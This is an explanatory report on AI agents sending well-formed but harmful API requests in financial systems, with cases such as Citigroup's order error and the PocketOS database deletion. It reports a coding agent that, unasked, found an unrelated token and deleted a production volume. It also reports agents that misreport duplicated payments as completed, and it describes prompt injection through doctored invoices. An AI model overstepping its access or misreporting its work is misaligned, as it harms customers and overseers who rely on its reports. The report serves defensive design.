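# Valid but Harmful API Requests by AI Agents in Financial Data Systems

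## What do schema and permission checks establish?

A valid but harmful API request passes checks of its format and the caller's permissions, but does damage when the system carries it out. An API, or application programming interface, is the set of operations that one program offers to others, such as paying an account, storing a price, or returning client records. "Valid" here means only that the request passed those two checks, not that it is right.

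Clerks and ordinary programs also pay the wrong accounts, but AI agents make the problem more pressing. These agents are language models that pursue a task by calling software tools and acting on the results. A conventional payment program takes the account number from a fixed field in a fixed file, whereas an agent may take it from an e-mail, a scanned invoice or an earlier reply, and it writes a new request each time.

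### An agent at a fund administrator

A financial firm's data usually comes from outside the firm, as price feeds, statements from the banks that hold its securities, invoices and client e-mails. Programs convert this material into common formats and match it to the firm's own identifiers. The firm stores the result in databases, which it uses to produce reports and make payments. Each stage mostly uses the previous stage's output without checking it, so an early error can reach the firm's reports and payments.

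An agent can enter at almost any of these points. Opus Fund Services (2026), a company that administers investment funds, announced a product that uses machine learning to extract data from an uploaded invoice, then generates a wire request for the client to approve. Juniper Square (2026) announced an agent that reads administrators' financial statements and workbooks and runs more than 150 consistency checks on them, with ordinary code doing the arithmetic. These company announcements are good evidence that such products exist, but not of how well they work. Payzun, Demirtaş and colleagues (2026) have validated such applications in financial institutions, and report in *Benchmarks Are Not Validation* that many now combine proprietary data with external tools and APIs. They argue that in finance an error in choosing a tool, filling in its parameters or applying permissions can matter more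 than the fluency of the final answer.

Take an invented fund administrator, a company that keeps the books of investment funds, values their holdings and pays their bills. Its agent has four tools:

- `submit_payment` sends money from a fund's bank account.
- `update_price` changes the stored price at which the administrator values a security.
- `query_positions` returns what a fund holds on a given date.
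- `query_clients` returns records about the funds' investors.

The agent uses a tool by emitting a tool call, a structured request made of the tool's name and a value for each argument. For `submit_payment` the administrator has written this schema in JSON, a common text format for structured data:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "payee":      { "type": "string",
                    "pattern": "^[A-Z]{2}[0-9]{2}[A-Z0-9]{11,30}$" },
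    "amount":     { "type": "number",
                    "exclusiveMinimum": 0, "maximum": 250000 },
    "currency":   { "enum": ["EUR", "GBP", "USD"] },
    "value_date": { "type": "string", "format": "date" }
  },
  "required": ["payee", "amount", "currency", "value_date"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

The `payee` is an IBAN, an international bank account number, and the value date is the day on which the money should arrive.

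### Following one payment

A member of staff forwards an invoice for 18,400 euros from a fund's auditor and asks the agent to pay it. The auditor's account is DE89370400440532013000. The agent calls `submit_payment` with these arguments:

```json
{ "payee": "DE02100100109307118603", "amount": 18400,
  "currency": "EUR", "value_date": "2026-10-15" }
```

That account belongs to somebody else.

Schema validation comes first. It accepts the request because the request has all four fields, a positive amount under the maximum, a permitted currency and a string in the shape of an IBAN. This check is looser than it looks. *JSON Schema Validation* (Wright, Andrews and Hutton, 2020) requires validators to leave the `format` keyword unenforced by default, so a validator with default settings would also accept "next Friday" as a value date. Patterns are not anchored by default either, so without the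 `^` and `$` in the schema, a longer string containing an IBAN would pass. An amount of 18,400.005 euros also passes, because the schema doesn't limit decimal places.

Tightening those rules would not help with the payee. Wright and colleagues ask a validator that enforces formats only to check syntax, not to find out whether the entity behind a value exists. *JSON Schema*, a newer draft that Dusseault, Wright and Andrews (2026) describe as not ready for implementers, makes this limit a rule by allowing a keyword to accept or reject input only on the basis of the schema and the input itself. Looking the account up in a supplier register counts as "outside verification", which the draft allows but leaves out of its scope. The rule also means that a payment that passes once will pass again if it is sent twice. The two check digits in an IBAN expose most typing errors, but they are correct in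 both of the account numbers above.

Some model providers now enforce the schema while the model writes. OpenAI's *Structured Outputs* documentation says that output will adhere to a supplied schema but warns that it "can still contain mistakes". With such a feature on, almost every request has the right format, so passing a format check provides little information. Enforcement may also lead the model to invent values. The documentation requires developers to mark every field as required and warns that a model trying to fit the schema can hallucinate when the input is unrelated to it. A model given an invoice without bank details might therefore invent a correctly formatted IBAN, unless the developer has allowed an empty value.

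Next, the payment service authenticates the request by verifying the secret key or signed token that came with it. Passing this check shows that the sender holds the agent's credential, but not that any person wanted this payment. The agent presents the same credential with every request, good or bad.

The service then compares the request with the agent's role or with its token's scope, which lists the operations the token permits. The agent has a scope for making payments, so the request passes, whoever the payee is. *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* (Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell), an extension to the most common standard for such tokens, explains that a scope can express read access to a profile but not permission to transfer 45 euros to Merchant A. The extension adds a field for the amount, the currency and the creditor's name and account, so that the account holder can consent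 to one particular payment and the servers can restrict the client to it. An agent that works unattended under its own credential may have no account holder to ask. The server then applies its policy for the client, and if that policy is merely "may initiate payments", the extra field adds no protection.

Last, the bank executes the payment. Under regulation 90 of the United Kingdom's *The Payment Services Regulations 2017* (December 2020 version), a payment is correct if the bank followed the unique identifier, here the account number. If the customer supplied the wrong number, the bank is not liable for defective execution, although it must make reasonable efforts to recover the money. Adding the auditor's name to the request would not make the bank liable, since it is responsible only for following the identifier. (The regulation does not cover services that compare names and account numbers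 before a payment.) The bank's confirmation therefore proves that 18,400 euros went to the account in the request, but nobody at any step compared that account with the one the auditor had given the administrator.

### Capability gates and the confused deputy

Per-call authorization would have made this comparison. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) distinguishes it from a capability gate, and developers often confuse the two. A capability gate fixes which tools an agent may use at all, while per-call authorization decides whether a particular request, with its argument values, is allowed in its context. The administrator has a gate that limits its agent to four tools, but it has no per-call authorization for `submit_payment`, so in practice the agent's permission to make payments lets it pay anyone.

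Security engineers call the resulting failure the confused deputy problem. Norm Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy* describes a "nearly true" incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler recorded usage statistics in a system directory, so the staff gave it permission to write to any file there. The directory also held the company's billing file. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and Tymshare lost the billing information.

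No component had malfunctioned. Hardy concluded that the compiler ran "with authority stemming from two sources", the user's and its own, and had no way to specify which it was using for a given write. He notes that rejecting that one file name would have left other sensitive files in the directory exposed, while rejecting the whole directory would have blocked users with legitimate reasons to write there. He and his colleagues added a system call for switching between the two authorities, but soon found applications that needed more than two.

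Hardy's preferred solution was the "capability", a reference that both identifies a particular object and authorizes its use. A user would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of the file's name. The term is confusing here because a capability gate does nearly the opposite, granting access to a whole tool without restricting the object it acts on. `submit_payment` with an unrestricted payee is much more like the compiler's licence for the directory than a capability in Hardy's sense.

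The administrator's agent is arguably in a worse position than Hardy's compiler. Hardy's user had an account on the machine, but the agent uses the administrator's authority on a destination it may have read in an invoice, and the invoice's author needs no access to the system.

### What three agent frameworks check by default

Few firms write the code between the model and its tools from scratch. In June 2026, Mellafe Zuvic published an audit of three widely available sets of such code: LangChain with its sister project LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to the payment company Stripe. Mellafe Zuvic read the public source code at fixed versions to determine whether, by default, it checks the concrete argument values of a tool call against a policy before the call takes effect, and refuses the call if the check fails or cannot run.

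All three had capability gates, and none had that check.

LangChain and LangGraph look up the tool by the name the model supplied, usually validate the shape of the arguments, and run the tool. Developers can attach callbacks that observe the call, but a callback's return value does not reliably stop it. They can also add a human approval step, which is absent by default. LlamaIndex works in much the same way. If the model names a tool that does not exist, it receives a "not found" result, and this triggers no security event. The Stripe toolkit restricts an agent to a list of actions and to the scope of its API key. Within those limits, it passes on the model's values for amount, currency, customer and several other fields.

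Mellafe Zuvic also ran a small demonstration, building a LangChain tool for changing a merchant's payout account, connecting it to a mock back end, and feeding in a fixed tool call that named the account `acct_ATTACKER_999`. LangChain's normal path made the change, and a companion test reproduced the result in LlamaIndex. Because the call was fixed, the demonstration shows only what the framework does with a bad request, not how often models produce one. The paper separately summarises a sweep of 27 models on that question.

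Mellafe Zuvic, the independent researcher who conducted the audit alone, presents a control called ScopeGate in the same paper and so has some interest in finding a gap for it to fill. The audit covers only public code, so it could not examine any internal checks in the remote service that Stripe also runs for agents. Mellafe Zuvic reports no attack on a live system and claims no formal vulnerability in any of the three products. The finding is about defaults and applies only where a developer exposes a tool with real effects and adds nothing to the standard path.

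A general-purpose library cannot contain one administrator's list of approved payees, and by Mellafe Zuvic's argument the list has to come from the operator, beyond the model's influence. But a library could include a compulsory check that refuses every payment until somebody has written the policy. The audited versions instead relied on developers to remember to write one.

Those who do remember can build the check with existing products. The AWS guidance *AGENTSEC02-BP02 Validate tool inputs and outputs* recommends strict schemas at the model, a second validation before the tool runs, and then rules on argument values at a gateway in front of the back end. For example, a rule might require an amount to be below an approved threshold or a date to be within an acceptable range. Neither rule would have stopped the payment to the wrong account, because its amount and date were ordinary. The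 gateway would need a rule that checks payees against a list, and somebody at the administrator would have to keep that list correct.

### Three origins of the same request

The account number in the example could be wrong for several reasons. The e-mail thread may have contained two suppliers' bank details, and the agent copied the wrong ones. The member of staff may have pasted another supplier's number into the instruction, which the agent then followed. Or a fraudster may have sent a doctored copy of the invoice, with either new bank details or a sentence that the agent treated as an instruction, a technique known as prompt injection. *Tool Chain Manipulation and Injection*, an entry in a risk catalogue from FINOS, an open-source body of the finance industry, describes this last route. In one of its scenarios, a customer service request leads an agent to make a legitimate payment with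 altered beneficiary details. The entry lists possible scenarios but gives no data on how often they occur.

In each case, an ordinary log of tool calls would contain the same entry, showing a `submit_payment` call with the same four values, the agent's credential, and all checks passed. A faulty invoice and a fraudulent one may even have identical contents and differ only in what their author intended.

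The cause of a bad payment request need not matter to the decision to refuse it, but it matters very much to the repair. Mellafe Zuvic argues that a check on values treats a call from an injected instruction and a call from a tampered model alike, and the same reasoning extends to honest error. The administrator would respond to a copying mistake by changing the agent or its instructions, and to a bad record by correcting the record. After a fraud, it would need to warn the bank and search for other requests that relied on information from the same sender.

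To tell the cases apart, a firm has to record, at the time of the call, where each value came from. *ToolFence* (2026) describes a reviewing model that examines one proposed tool call at a time and can receive such a record, with every argument labelled as coming from the user, the output of a named tool or the agent's own model. These labels narrow the possible explanations but can still leave more than one. An account number that the agent copied from a retrieved invoice gets the same label whether the supplier mistyped it or a thief put it there.

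## Where have valid requests already caused damage?

The best-documented harmful request in finance came from a human trader at Citigroup in 2022. The clearest case involving an AI agent happened outside finance in April 2026, when a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. Agents have also been operating in customers' accounts at large US banks, but the reports from October and November 2026 do not establish widespread losses. None of these cases is a confirmed loss that an AI agent caused inside a regulated financial institution.

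### Citigroup's $444 billion order

On the morning of 2 May 2022, Citigroup's London trading firm received a request to sell futures on a world share index. A trader wanted to hedge part of the resulting exposure by selling $58 million of European shares. One of the two tools for building such an order was unavailable, so the trader typed it directly into the firm's order management system, PTE. The form accepted either a dollar value or a quantity of index units, and the trader entered 58 million as the quantity, with each unit worth about $7,700. The resulting basket contained 349 share orders worth a total of $444 billion, according to the *Final Notice* (2024) in which the United Kingdom's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) explains its fine. A format check could not have caught the mistake, because 58 million is an acceptable number in either field.

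The trader did check the result, but only in one PTE field, which multiplied the quantity by the index's closing price from the previous day. The price feed was down that morning and PTE used −1 as the price, so the field showed −58,000,000, the figure the trader expected. Other fields on the same screen showed the true total. This was a silent failure, an error that returns a normal-looking result and raises no alarm. An agent that confirmed its order by reading only that field would have made the same mistake.

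PTE then opened a box with 711 warnings, which showed only the first 18 lines without scrolling. Some came from hard blocks, which a trader cannot override, and the rest from soft blocks, which a trader can. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the Bank of England's supervisor of large financial firms, counts 65 hard blocks. The trader could choose "Override soft warnings" or "Cancel all", and overrode the warnings without reading the whole list. One of them, at the bottom, concerned the basket's total value but gave no figure. It read "Due to lack of market data, Wave notional cannot be found", where "wave notional" is the firm's term for that total. A final confirmation box did show a total, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

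The FCA traced what happened to the 349 orders:

| What happened | Share orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Hard blocks in PTE stopped them | 58 | $248bn |
| The trading system refused them on arrival | 7 | $7bn |
| The trading system suspended them during execution | 242 | $163bn |
| No control stopped them | 42 | $24.6bn |

Citigroup's controls blocked $255 billion before trading began, and $189 billion reached an algorithm that spreads sales over the day. Because the algorithm sold slowly, it had sold only $1.4 billion of shares when the trader cancelled the order at 09:10:30, about 14 minutes after sending it. It had sold part of nearly every order it received, including those the system later suspended.

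Hard blocks stopped more than half of the basket by value, so this case is only a partial example of a request that passes every check. The rest got through because the blocks applied a $2 billion limit to each share order separately, and the average order was worth about $1.3 billion.

A hard limit on the basket's total value would have stopped the whole basket. Citigroup's New York desk had used such a limit since 2013, and it stood at $4 billion by the time of the incident, but the firm had never extended it to London. According to the FCA, a hard limit relative to each share's average daily trading volume would also have cancelled all the orders. Citigroup had that limit for orders sent directly to exchanges, but not for those sent through its algorithms. It added both limits within two weeks and cut the maximum for a single share order to $250 million.

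The fund administrator's `submit_payment` schema has the same weakness as Citigroup's hard blocks. It caps each payment at 250,000, but an agent could send a hundred payments of 200,000 and every one would pass.

Another control was too loose. The trading system suspended sales of a share once its price had moved by a set percentage since the order arrived. Staff had raised this threshold from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, and nobody reviewed it until after the incident. The control suspended eight orders on the day of the incident.

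Monitoring did not help either. Within six seconds, the trading system issued 284 alerts, one for each incoming order above $25 million. The team that normally watched for them was on leave, and the desk covering for it did not escalate them. That desk was answering clients' questions about the falling market and calling the firm's other trading desks to find the cause. A second team's system filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts, by the PRA's count. The team sent an e-mail about the problem at 09:31, some 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled.

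The trader had found the error by chance, while checking whether a junior colleague had recorded the client's trade. The risk screen showed a short position of $800 million and growing, when it should have shown a long position of about $1.1 billion.

Citigroup lost $48 million. An index of European shares outside the United Kingdom fell just over 4% from its previous close within five minutes of the first sales. The FCA fined the firm £27,766,200 and the PRA fined it £33,880,000, both after a 30% discount for settling. The PRA's fine covers four years of weak controls. In August 2020, for example, Citigroup's internal auditors had reported that nobody monitored whether traders' overrides of soft limits in PTE were appropriate. The PRA also found that the firm had tested each system separately but never how an order flowed through all of them.

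### Two earlier errors at the same firm

The PRA's notice also describes smaller incidents, including two in which the harmful orders looked more ordinary than the $444 billion basket. Neither involved an AI agent.

In May 2018, a client wanted to move a holding from another bank to Citigroup. For one of the shares, Citigroup had to place offsetting orders to buy and sell 3,516,027 shares at the closing price. The exchange rejected both orders because each exceeded its €20 million limit for a single order. A Citigroup desk saw that the purchase had failed, split it into two smaller orders and sent the first, for 2,000,000 shares with no price limit. The second missed the closing auction. The desk noticed the rejected sale only after the auction had ended.

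The purchase pushed up the closing price because there was no sale to offset it. The price fell back the next morning, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million. The purchase order was for the right share and within the exchange's limit. It did harm only because the matching sale was missing, and Citigroup's monitoring system did not link the two orders. The exchange's check had worked, but the desk treated the rejection as a size problem and corrected only the size. An agent that rewrites its tool call after an error message until the call passes could easily make the same mistake.

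In the other incident, in May 2021, a client sent Citigroup an order for one share, and the firm's software began sending orders to the exchange at about 600 per second. The exchange noticed the abnormal behaviour at 14:27. Citigroup's staff stopped it at 14:45, after the software had generated 1,066,493 orders.

The cause was a change made that January, when Citigroup switched off some checks in its order router because another system already performed them. A bug meant the change also disabled the router's checks on duplicate orders, volume and price. The staff who monitored the algorithm received no warning because the duplicate check would have sent it. The PRA gives no figure for a loss. A working duplicate check would have stopped the repeated orders, and testing the router after the January change might have revealed that the check was off.

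### PocketOS

In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, Jer Crane describes a much clearer case of a request passing the checks. Crane founded PocketOS, whose customers use its software to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. His developers used Cursor, a coding tool, with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it found that a credential did not match.

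The agent tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, a unit of disk storage, at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway, though nobody had asked it to delete anything. It searched for an API token, found one in a file unrelated to its task, and used it to send Railway a single `volumeDelete` request with the volume's identifier. The volume contained the production database, which customers were using. Railway kept the volume's backups on the same volume, so the request deleted those too. Crane says this took nine seconds.

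No check blocked the request, which had the right format and a genuine token. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove internet domain names, but Crane writes that Railway's tokens had no limits by operation, environment or resource. PocketOS did not know that the token therefore also permitted the deletion. Railway's API did not require confirmation.

Crane blames both vendors. A token restricted to domain names would have stopped this request. A confirmation that the agent could not complete by itself, such as a message to a member of staff, would also have stopped it. Backups stored elsewhere would have reduced the loss. A list of permitted tools would probably not have helped, because the agent sent the request with `curl`, which developers use for all kinds of web requests.

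PocketOS had relied partly on written instructions to the agent. In the text that Crane calls its confession, the agent quotes a rule against running "destructive/irreversible git commands" without an explicit request. Git tracks versions of code, so the rule, read literally, did not cover a request to Railway. The agent also wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. That explanation is plausible, but a language model wrote it afterwards in response to a question, so it is weak evidence of what led to the deletion.

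The next morning, people arrived to collect rental cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, then helped its customers rebuild later bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation e-mails. Some newer customers had no account in the restored database, but Stripe was still billing them. Crane expected correcting those records to take weeks.

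Nearly all the public detail comes from Crane, an angry customer who had already contacted lawyers. He wrote about 30 hours after the deletion, when Railway had not yet told him whether it could recover the data, so his account does not show how much PocketOS permanently lost. Crane says Railway's chief executive replied to him publicly, "That 1000% shouldn't be possible. We have evals for this." The reply suggests that Railway did not intend to allow such a deletion, but it does not confirm every technical detail.

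Other public records add little independent evidence. The AI Incident Database's *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) copies a trade-press article that closely follows Crane's post. The article dates the deletion to "Friday, April 25", but that day was a Saturday. The correct date is almost certainly 24 April, because Crane places the deletion on the Friday after a Railway announcement of 23 April. The OECD labels the summary in its *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* as AI-generated.

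PocketOS is not a financial firm, but the same failure could occur at the fund administrator. Suppose its agent is only allowed to read holdings, but a forgotten configuration file contains a token that can also change prices. If the agent has access to that file, it could find the token and use it to change a price, and the pricing service would accept the request because the token permits it.

### Agents in US bank accounts

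*Scoop* (Mills, 2026), published by the news site Axios on 22 October, reports that major American banks were worried about third-party agents they had detected inside customer accounts. The customers had generally given the agents permission, along with their usernames and passwords. Most banks forbid this and require customers to log in themselves. Some banks had also tracked agents that contacted call centres or appeared to act independently of their users' instructions.

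A login of this kind passes the bank's checks because the credentials are real, and it gives the agent access to everything the customer can do. A customer may want an agent only to review a month's spending, but the password also lets it make payments. The bank cannot see what the customer asked the agent to do. One bank executive told Mills that it was hard to tell one agent from another, or an agent with the user's authority from one without it. Speakers in American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* say this is difficult because banks built their fraud and identity defences for humans.

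There is little evidence of actual harm. Mills cited unnamed sources for the claim that agents had gone beyond their instructions, and described no particular payment. A spokesperson for Morgan Stanley, one of the banks in the article, told her that the bank had not observed "rogue AI agents accessing our platforms". Reuters then confirmed with two people that banks were blocking agents. Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts*, which relays the Reuters report, adds that there are no confirmed reports of customers losing money through the activity described. IBTimes UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts* concludes that the reports do not establish widespread unauthorised transfers or customer losses.

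The reports also conflict on how well banks can detect agents. A banking industry source told Reuters that banks typically spot and block transactions by agents that use customers' credentials, which is hard to reconcile with the executive's remark to Mills. Rick Wurster, chief executive of the large broker Charles Schwab, said that the firm was blocking attempts by major agents in the "tens and twenties" each week, according to IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts*. That is few for a firm of Schwab's size, but the figure includes only attempts by agents that Schwab recognised.

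Banks have mostly responded by separating read access from the ability to move money. Morgan Stanley has begun blocking third-party agents from its platforms altogether. Citi does not let them log in to accounts or make transactions but allows limited read-only access through approved data providers. Schwab is building connections through which outside agents could retrieve balances and do research but not move money. These connections use the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for linking AI applications to tools. As IBTimes UK notes, the protocol does not itself make a connection read-only, so Schwab has to impose that restriction through the permissions it grants.

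These restrictions are capability gates. They prevent a budgeting assistant from making a payment, but they don't help a customer who wants an agent to pay bills. The broker Robinhood offers separate agent accounts for that purpose. American Banker reports that these accounts isolate the agent's funds from the customer's other money, set limits and include an off switch for the agent. Robinhood leaves the risk of a mistaken payment with the customer, who could lose only what the account contained.

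### Who pays for an agent's mistake?

Banks have also tried to settle in advance who bears such losses. *AI Financial Assistant Risks Shift to You as Banks Rewrite Terms* (2026), an article on the business advice site Under30CEO, reports that the first changes came in October 2026, when JPMorgan and Bank of America made customers responsible for the outside agents they authorise. Citi and PNC updated their terms in mid-November, and Citizens sent its customers a similar warning.

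According to TechRadar's *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers*, Citi's new terms say that the bank treats anything a customer's third-party agent does as authorised by the customer, even if the agent makes a mistake or someone hacks it. A Citi spokesperson said the bank wanted to make the risks clearer and to reinforce that customers who grant such access are responsible for what happens through it. Customers who use Citi's own AI tools take on no extra liability.

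In a November e-mail, Ally Bank told customers that AI services could misunderstand instructions or take unintended actions, which could cause significant losses. Chase cautioned that authorised transactions might not be reversible if somebody misuses a customer's financial information. These warnings do not automatically override federal consumer protection law, according to Black Enterprise's *Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes* (2026), which reports both.

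Federal rules usually cap what consumers owe for unauthorised electronic transfers, so a customer's protection depends largely on whether the transfer counts as unauthorised. A customer could argue that an agent with permission to view balances had no permission to send money. The bank could answer that the customer knowingly gave away the password. The industry source who spoke to Reuters said that such activity is not automatically unauthorised if the account holder shared the login voluntarily. Under30CEO warns that Regulation E, the main federal rule on these transfers, may not apply neatly in that situation, and adds that regulators have not yet written clear rules for software that acts on a customer's behalf.

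New terms of service cannot settle that question by themselves, because a customer may still have a claim under federal law, depending on the facts. Bank of America was still working out who would be liable for payments that an AI agent authorises, according to IBTimes UK. Its chief executive, Brian Moynihan, said in October that the bank was working with AI providers to ensure that a human authorises any money leaving an account.

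A fund administrator would be in a weaker position than a consumer. Business accounts often receive less protection, and an administrator that runs its own agent would struggle to claim that a stranger sent the payment.

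## How can a valid instruction move money or change records wrongly?

A write request changes something outside the agent, such as a bank balance or a stored price. The fund administrator's agent has two tools for this, `submit_payment` and `update_price`. A write can be valid and still have the wrong values, act on the wrong records, run more than once, or use information that has changed since the agent read it.

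*MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) defines a "semantic parameter error" as a call with the right tool and format but the wrong values, such as swapped identities or wrong dates. *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents* (Liu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes three silent failures: the agent skips a required action, takes an extra one, or calls the right function with wrong values. This list omits requests that were correct when the agent planned them but wrong by the time they ran.

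### Wrong currency, unit or sign

Suppose a Tokyo law firm bills one of the funds 5,800,000 yen, payable to its account at a London bank. The administrator has raised the schema's maximum from 250,000 to 10 million so that the agent can also pay for securities. The agent sends this:

```json
{ "payee": "GB29NWBK60161331926819", "amount": 5800000,
  "currency": "USD", "value_date": "2026-10-30" }
```

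Every field is valid. The payee is a correctly formatted IBAN and belongs to the law firm, the amount is positive and under the maximum, USD is a permitted currency, and the date is a real date. But the invoice was for 5,800,000 yen, or about $38,667 at an assumed 150 yen to the dollar, so the fund has overpaid by about $5.76 million. The digits in the request match those on the invoice, so a person who compared only the numbers would not notice the error.

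The schema makes this mistake more likely because its list of currencies has no code for yen. If the model provider enforces the schema while the model generates the request, the model cannot produce "JPY" even when it has read the invoice correctly. It must convert the amount, stop, or choose a wrong code. *SPRING-5* (2026), a study of tool documentation, found a similar conflict in a set of test calls, where four expected answers were values that the schema excluded.

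The old maximum of 250,000 would have stopped this payment, but it would still have let the agent pay a bill for 240,000 yen, worth $1,600, as 240,000 dollars.

*ReflectPO* (2026), which presents a method for training agents to recover from mistakes, includes a test run with nearly the same error. A user asked for a budget limit equivalent to 20,000 yuan, and the tool expected dollars. The agent noted that it had to convert the amount, but it sent the conversion request and the budget request together. It didn't yet have the converted figure, 2,857.14, so it sent 20,000, which the budget tool accepted. The agent corrected the limit with another request at the next step, but it couldn't have recalled a payment that way.

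The error can also arise after the model has written its call. Agents usually reach a tool through an adapter, code that translates the call for the program behind the tool. *Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software* (2026) describes adapters that fill in defaults or rewrite arguments, so that a call satisfies the schema but runs the wrong operation. If the administrator's adapter filled in "USD" whenever the currency was missing, it would produce the same overpayment.

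Unit errors cause similar trouble in `update_price`. Most London shares trade in pence, but the administrator stores prices in pounds. If the agent stores a price of 412 pence as 412, the recorded value of a 10,000-share holding rises from £41,200 to £4.12 million. No money moves at once, but investors may then buy into the fund or leave it at the wrong value. Citigroup's trader also made a unit error, by typing a dollar value into a quantity field.

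The schema can lead an agent to use the wrong sign, because `submit_payment` accepts only positive amounts. Suppose a supplier sends a credit note for −3,200 euros, meaning the supplier owes the fund that amount. An agent that drops the minus sign to satisfy the schema pays the supplier 3,200 euros, which leaves the fund 6,400 euros worse off than it should be.

### Wrong records

A search by name often returns more than one record. For example, the administrator might value two classes of shares in the same company, with nearly identical names and very different prices. If someone asks the agent to correct the price of class B, it might take the first search result and change the price of class A instead. Both identifiers exist, so checking that the security is real would not catch the error.

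*Beyond the All-in-One Agent* (2026), a benchmark of agents in business workflows, reports that models repeatedly called the correct tool with values that had the wrong business meaning. In some tasks that required assigning a case to a particular person, the agent supplied another user or an invented ID.

A request can also reach the wrong environment. Suppose the administrator keeps a test copy of its price database, where staff try out corrections. The test and live databases accept the same `update_price` call, and its arguments don't specify which one to change. The call goes to the address in a configuration file, so if that address is wrong, a test correction changes live prices. PocketOS's agent wrote that it had guessed its deletion would affect only the staging environment.

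Other requests select too many records. Suppose `update_price` has an optional date, and omitting it applies the new price to every date on record. An agent asked to correct one bond's price for 30 September could leave out the date and overwrite years of prices. A limit on the number of requests would not prevent this, because the agent sent only one.

An agent can also make the opposite error and leave records out. In a test run from *OfficePrism* (2026), another benchmark of business tasks, an agent had to check three employees involved in a fraud investigation and file an alert naming those whose contracts expired before 31 December 2025. It treated 29 October 2025 as later than that date, so it omitted an employee who belonged on the list, and nothing in such an alert shows that a name is missing.

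### One invoice, three payments

Suppose the agent sends a correct request to pay a $40,000 invoice. The bank makes the payment, but its reply gets lost and the agent sees only a timeout. The agent sends the request again, the bank pays again, and this reply gets lost too. The agent sends a third request, and the bank pays a third time. This time the reply arrives, and the agent reports that it has paid the invoice. The fund has now paid $120,000 on a $40,000 debt.

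A timeout leaves the outcome of an agent's request unknown. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) distinguishes three possibilities: the request has failed for good, it is still running, or it has finished but the result is not yet visible. Without further protection, sending the request again is safe only in the first case.

An agent that gets no reply to a payment request could check the bank statement before paying again. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested how nine models recover from such faults in simulated billing, e-mail and other services. Checking worked well when the original action had taken effect and only the reply was lost. The six strongest models duplicated 0.5% of those actions. But when the original request was still on its way, they found no record of the action, tried again and created a duplicate in 56% of runs.

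Li proves that checking the statement before retrying cannot guarantee that a payment is made exactly once. Suppose an agent always gets the payment made within 10 minutes if the original request never ran. It must then send a new request within those 10 minutes. If the original instead runs after 20 minutes, the agent sees the same timeout and the same empty statement during the first 10, so it still sends the new request, and the supplier is paid twice. Waiting before the check makes a duplicate less likely, but rules it out only if the bank guarantees a maximum delay. When Li let delays range from 40 seconds to 2 hours, waiting an hour cut the duplicate rate from 66% to 16%.

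An idempotency key lets the agent retry a request without knowing what happened to the first attempt. The agent attaches this identifier to its request, and the bank executes only one request per key. Li's simulated billing service follows Stripe's rules for repeated keys. It returns the original result if the request details are the same and an error if they differ. If the agent had put the key `invoice-2291` on all three requests, the bank would have paid the $40,000 only once.

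Using a new key for each retry defeats this protection. The bank treats `pay-1`, `pay-2` and `pay-3` as separate payments, so it pays three times and the excess is again $80,000. In Li's tests of delayed requests, agents retried with the original key 432 times without causing a duplicate. They made up a new key only twice, for example by adding `-retry1` to the old one, and caused a duplicate both times. Two cases are very few, but the result follows directly from how keys work. More often, agents sent the first request without a key and added one when they retried. The later key cannot protect the first request, and 68% of these 56 retries caused duplicates.

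The wording of a prompt can make a model choose the wrong key. Liu and colleagues showed GPT-5.6 Luna, one of OpenAI's models, a valid key and an invalid extra one. Luna retried with the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions when they labelled the extra key "Alternative key string", but in only 10 when they labelled it "Candidate recovery key". In 11 other decisions with the second label, Luna retried with the invalid key. Two other OpenAI models chose correctly every time.

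A good key identifies the piece of work, such as one invoice, and stays the same for every attempt, as *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) instead computes the key from the agent's identity, the action, its contents and a time window. A retry after the window ends would have a new key, and the bank would pay twice. The formula could also block a legitimate payment, because `submit_payment` has no field for an invoice number. Two genuine bills for the same amount from the same supplier could produce the same key, and the bank would pay only one.

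The bank has to enforce the key as well, as *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (2026) points out. If two copies of a request arrive together and the bank looks up the key for both before recording either, it finds no record and pays both. *When AI Agents Commit* (2026) avoids this by recording the identifier in the same database transaction as the action, so that the second copy has to wait for the first. Banks and software firms may also keep keys for only a limited time. The default in *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) is 24 hours. A key also cannot correct a mistake in the payment itself, so a request with a valid key but the wrong account number will still pay the wrong account once.

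Some software automatically resends requests after a timeout without notice to the model, so an action can be repeated without the agent deciding to repeat it. When Li added automatic resending, the share of runs in which every action happened exactly once fell from 72% to 50%. An agent on a long task may also pay again because the record of the first payment no longer fits in the text it can process. In 90% of Li's main-experiment runs with a duplicate, the agent reported that it had completed the task, so the final report may give no warning of the error.

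### Acting on outdated state

A correct request can become wrong while the agent is working. Suppose a fund must always keep at least $20,000 in cash.

1. At 10:00 the agent reads a balance of $120,000 and calculates that a $60,000 payment will leave $60,000.
2. At 10:02 a member of staff pays $50,000 to a departing investor, so the balance falls to $70,000.
3. At 10:05 the agent sends its payment. The account holds enough money, so the bank pays, leaving $10,000.

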